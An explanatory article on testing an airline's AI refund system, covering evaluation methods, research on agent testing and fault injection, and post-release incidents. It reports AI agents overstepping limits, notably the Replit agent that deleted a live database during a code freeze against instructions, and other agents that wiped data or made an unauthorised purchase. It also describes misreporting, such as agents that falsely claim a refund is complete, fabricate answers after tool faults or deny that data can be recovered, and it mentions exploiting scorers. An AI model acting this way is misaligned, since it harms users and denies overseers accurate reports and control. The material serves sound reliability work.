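The table below assumes that the airline runs each test competently. The classifier test compares labels on held-out emails, checks calibration and includes some edited emails. In the reply test, an LLM judge reads drafts, with the refund policy and a rubric in its prompt. The agent test runs every task several times on a copy of the booking system, compares the end state with an answer key and searches the transcript for required and forbidden calls. It doesn't check the wording of messages, which the reply test covers.

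| Failure | Classifier test | Reply test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent error on one class | Caught: recall for each class shows it | Partly: only if testers group the drafts by request type | Partly: often too few tasks of each type |
| Wrong probabilities | Caught: calibration check | Partly: only if the model states its confidence | Partly: only if the agent states its confidence |
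| Changed inputs | Partly: edited emails cover only expected changes | Partly: only if testers add new kinds of email | Partly: only if testers alter the requests or data |
| Sensitivity to wording | Caught: reword an email and compare labels | Partly: harmless differences hide harmful ones | Partly: every rewording needs more full runs |
| Fabricated fact in fluent text | Missed: no text to check | Partly: the judge needs the facts and can still err | Missed: the records look the same |
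| Missing caveat | Missed: no text to check | Partly: only if the rubric lists it | Missed: the records look the same |
| Action claimed but not taken | Missed: no actions | Missed: the sentence reads well | Caught: the records show no payment |
| Harmful side effect | Missed: no actions | Missed: the message needn't mention it | Partly: only if the scorer checks unrelated records |
| Rule broken on the way to success | Missed: no steps | Missed: the judge sees only the message | Partly: only for rules on the tester's list |
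| Inconsistency between runs | Missed: one trial per email, though fixed classifiers rarely vary | Partly: only if testers score several drafts | Caught: repeated trials |
| Poor recovery from a tool error | Missed: no tools | Missed: no tools | Partly: only if the harness makes tools fail |
| Exploited scorer | Missed: a shortcut gives the right label | Missed: a draft that suits the judge scores well | Partly: the transcript may show it |

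Even a failure marked "caught" can be missed if the scoring is faulty. Researchers have found wrong labels in ImageNet, an LLM judge that overlooked missing elements, and broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. "Partly" usually means someone has to anticipate the failure and add a group, a criterion, a forbidden call or a faulty tool to the test.

### Three failures at the airline

Some refund requests reach the airline through travel agencies, which put a cover note above the passenger's message. Suppose the classifier labels nearly all of these emails "other", so they never reach the drafting model or the agent and the passengers get no reply. An engineer who calculates recall separately for agency emails will see the problem. But the drafting model and the agent can both score 100% on their own tests, because employees wrote the test tasks from emails the classifier had recognised as refund requests.

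Another passenger asks about her 240-euro refund and her hotel bill. The agent pays the refund correctly but tells her the airline will cover up to 150 euros for the hotel, which the policy doesn't offer. Her email had the right label and the payment records match the answer key, so only the reply test can catch the invented promise. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a similar failure in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, where a chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

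On a busy day, the booking system returns only part of a payment record, with the 200-euro fare but not the 40 euros of tax. The agent refunds 200 euros and writes that this is the full amount. The classifier labelled the email correctly, and the judge may pass the message because it agrees with the record the agent retrieved. The answer key would reveal the missing 40 euros, but only if the harness cuts the record short during the test. Otherwise, the failure never occurs and the agent passes.

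### Why good parts can make a bad whole

If an agent needs 20 steps, gets each one right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of completing a run without an error. It would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time for 90% of its runs to be free of errors.

This calculation treats every error as final, but agents correct some of their mistakes. If an agent has a 5% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance of recovering at each later step, it finishes on track 68% of the time.

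Other errors make later ones more likely. If the agent misreads a ticket as flexible, it will probably look up the wrong fare rule, calculate the wrong amount and explain it wrongly to the passenger. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes how one flawed early step can cascade like this and become visible only at the end. The paper adds that long transcripts weaken a model's reasoning. If this lowers the agent's accuracy to 90% per step over its last ten steps, its chance of a flawless run falls from 36% to 21%.

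Because errors cluster, an average score per step is a poor measure of how many runs are flawless. Suppose 10% of runs go wrong halfway and every later step in them is wrong. The agent gets 95% of all steps right, and 90% of its runs are flawless. If every run instead contains one wrong step out of 20, the agent still gets 95% of steps right, but none of its runs is flawless. The airline therefore has to test complete runs.

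A system can also fail even when each part seems to work. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. At the airline, the search tool could return last year's refund policy, and the drafting model could quote it accurately.

Adding a second agent as a checker may prevent fewer mistakes than its test score suggests. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents built on the same model, because such agents tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose the refund agent makes a mistake in 5% of cases, and the checker missed 10% of mistakes in its own test. Multiplying these rates gives an expected 0.5% of refunds going out wrong. If the checker shares the refund agent's weaknesses and catches only 40% of its actual mistakes, 3% of refunds will go out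 wrong.

### What developers of agents test

Developers mostly test the parts of an agent that behave predictably. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% went to the part in which the model plans. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. This emphasis is partly sensible, since a tool such as a fare calculator has exact right answers and takes little effort to test. But an engineer who rewords the refund agent's prompt may break the agent without any test failing.

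Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects. Of these, 87.3% had conventional software tests and 49.7% had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or adversarial testing. Only 5.1% had tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in an email or web page that the agent reads) or similar attacks.

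At least one security or safety test appeared in 60.5% of the projects. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, performance and resilience. Dai and colleagues recorded whether tests existed but did not measure how well they worked. Companies may also keep tests outside their public code.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how thorough the tests are in ten widely used agents. It focused on scaffold code that depends on the model's output, such as code that reads an amount from a tool call and passes it to a payment service. On average, the tests ran only 44% of the lines in this code, from 5% for RD-Agent to 93% for Kimi Code.

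A test can also run a line without checking its result. Xiong and colleagues therefore inserted small artificial bugs and counted how many made a test fail. On average, 33.6% did. They then generated tests with their own tool, and these exposed 122 real bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. The tool's tests found only 43 of 250 known bugs from the projects' past.

### Making tools fail on purpose

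Testers can deliberately make a tool fail, a method called fault injection, to see how an agent handles errors. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents this way on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests. Every task had another route to the answer. Over 2,100 runs, the agents recovered and answered correctly 19% to 68% of the time, depending on the model. In 6% to 26% of runs, they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In the rest, they either reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result.

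The type of fault explained more of the variation in false answers than the choice of model did. When the system denied access to a file, agents usually admitted failure and gave a false answer in 15% of runs. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible-looking data, they gave a false answer in 38% of runs. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 after reading half the rows, when the correct figure was $48,750. The 38% probably understates the danger, because the fault happened to have no effect in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

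Agents that kept retrying a visibly failing call mostly admitted failure in the end. When the data was incomplete or garbled, the agent repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, so it had probably not noticed the fault. Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that supervised the agent and compared its final answer with the tools' outputs, mainly using ordinary code. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56% and false ones fell from 17% to 11%. Such a comparison would not catch the refund agent's 200 euros, because that amount does appear in the record.

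*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models of different sizes in three scaffolds, using faults based on failures reported in 57,240 discussion threads about open-source tool servers. The faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, yet 88% to 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and scaffold. Monitoring only crashes and timeouts would therefore miss most of this damage. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one.

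These results look worse than those of Rabanser and colleagues, who found that most of their 15 models handled tool faults well. The difficulty of the tests may explain much of the difference. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a 20% probability, so retrying probably often worked. Permanent faults made up 91% of the fault profile used by Iannillo and colleagues, so their study is a stress test rather than an estimate of normal operation. Rabanser and colleagues also included stronger models. The airline should test its agent with both temporary errors and incomplete records that trigger no error.

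### Damage after release

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company, SaaStr. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reports that the agent had ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

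The Replit agent broke a rule, caused a harmful side effect and made a false statement about the damage. An agent test on a copy of the database could have exposed the broken rule and the deletion if the testers had thought to simulate a code freeze. To catch the false statement, a scorer would also have had to check the agent's message against the ways the data could actually be restored. The agent's later statement that it "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation for any mistake.

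Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company automatically separated development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data and began work on a planning-only mode for the agent. Separate databases limit the damage even from failures that testers didn't anticipate.

Rabanser and colleagues group the Replit deletion with two other incidents, an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent and illegal business advice from a New York City chatbot. They write that internal assessments had judged the system capable in each case. They also found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model in customer service tests, a finding directly relevant to the airline.

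Similar incidents continued in 2026. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes how an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season of a TV show. An employee watching would have little chance of stopping a nine-second deletion, so limits on what the agent can do have to be in place beforehand.

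Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security software, so it benefits from concern about such cases. We also can't judge how risky agents are from the count alone, because 188 incidents in a million tasks is a much higher rate than 188 in a billion. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes but not to calculate failure rates.

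### Combining tests before and after release

The airline can start with its quickest tests. It checks the classifier on held-out emails and the fare calculator on known fares. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) describes how to test the scaffold in a similar way, by replacing the model with scripted replies and checking the recorded run. If a scripted reply contains a request for a payment of minus 240 euros, the scaffold should block it every time. These tests are repeatable, but they can't show whether the real model would request such a payment.

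An LLM judge then scores drafts, and employees check a sample. Finally, the complete agent runs on the copied booking system. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Once an agent passes nearly all of a set of tasks, engineers can rerun the set after every change to check that nothing has broken.

After release, the airline needs other methods as well. Anthropic's guide compares six, which the airline could use like this:

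| Method | Main strength | Main weakness | Use at the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Fast, and no passenger is affected | False confidence if tasks differ from real requests | Before release and after every change |
| Production monitoring | Covers real requests at full scale | Problems reach passengers first, and there is no answer key | Continuously after release |
| A/B tests, which assign users at random to two versions | Measure real outcomes | Take days or weeks and rarely explain the result | For major changes |
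| User feedback | Reveals unexpected problems | Few users write, mostly about severe problems | Continuously |
| Reading transcripts | Finds subtle faults | Slow, and covers few runs | A weekly sample |
| Systematic human studies | Best judgements of quality | Expensive, and raters can disagree | To check the LLM judge |

Monitoring can detect a change without identifying its cause. If the share of emails that the classifier flags falls from 12% to 8%, passengers may be sending fewer refund requests, or the classifier may be missing more of them. An employee has to label a new sample of emails to find out.

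Detailed records help developers diagnose an agent's failures. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, retell how users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed easily available information. Its developers couldn't tell whether bad searches, poor choice of sources or broken tools caused this until they began recording the agent's steps in production. Ge and colleagues surveyed 355 papers and found many controlled evaluations but less evidence from sustained operation, so researchers know less about which of these methods work over months of use.

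Anthropic compares the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where one layer stops what slips through a hole in another. If three layers each miss 20% of failures independently, only 0.8% get through all three. But the layers can also miss the same failures. Employees who forgot about travel agencies when they wrote the test tasks may also forget them when they choose which transcripts to read. Randomly sampling all incoming emails, including those labelled "other", would help prevent this.

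The airline also has to repeat the affected tests whenever it changes the prompt, model, tools or policy. How much evidence it needs depends on the agent's freedom to act. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST announced its draft TEVV-Athlon framework on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The framework is a method for designing an assessment of a classifier, language model or AI agent around an organisation's own goals. Pan and colleagues summarise its four stages as stating the objectives, constructing evaluations that fit the context, applying the measurements and questioning the resulting evidence. NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. Its "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the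 concepts the organisation wants to measure.

Starting with objectives could change what the airline tests. Suppose its objective is that every passenger owed a refund receives the right amount within fourteen days. The ignored emails from travel agencies would count as failures, even if the drafting model and the agent have perfect scores on their own tests.

An article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that it covered the right risk, and suggests that NIST is trying to avoid this. But the framework can't stop a company from choosing an easy objective. If the airline's only objective were for the agent to settle 90% of the requests that reach it, the assessment would again leave out the agency passengers.
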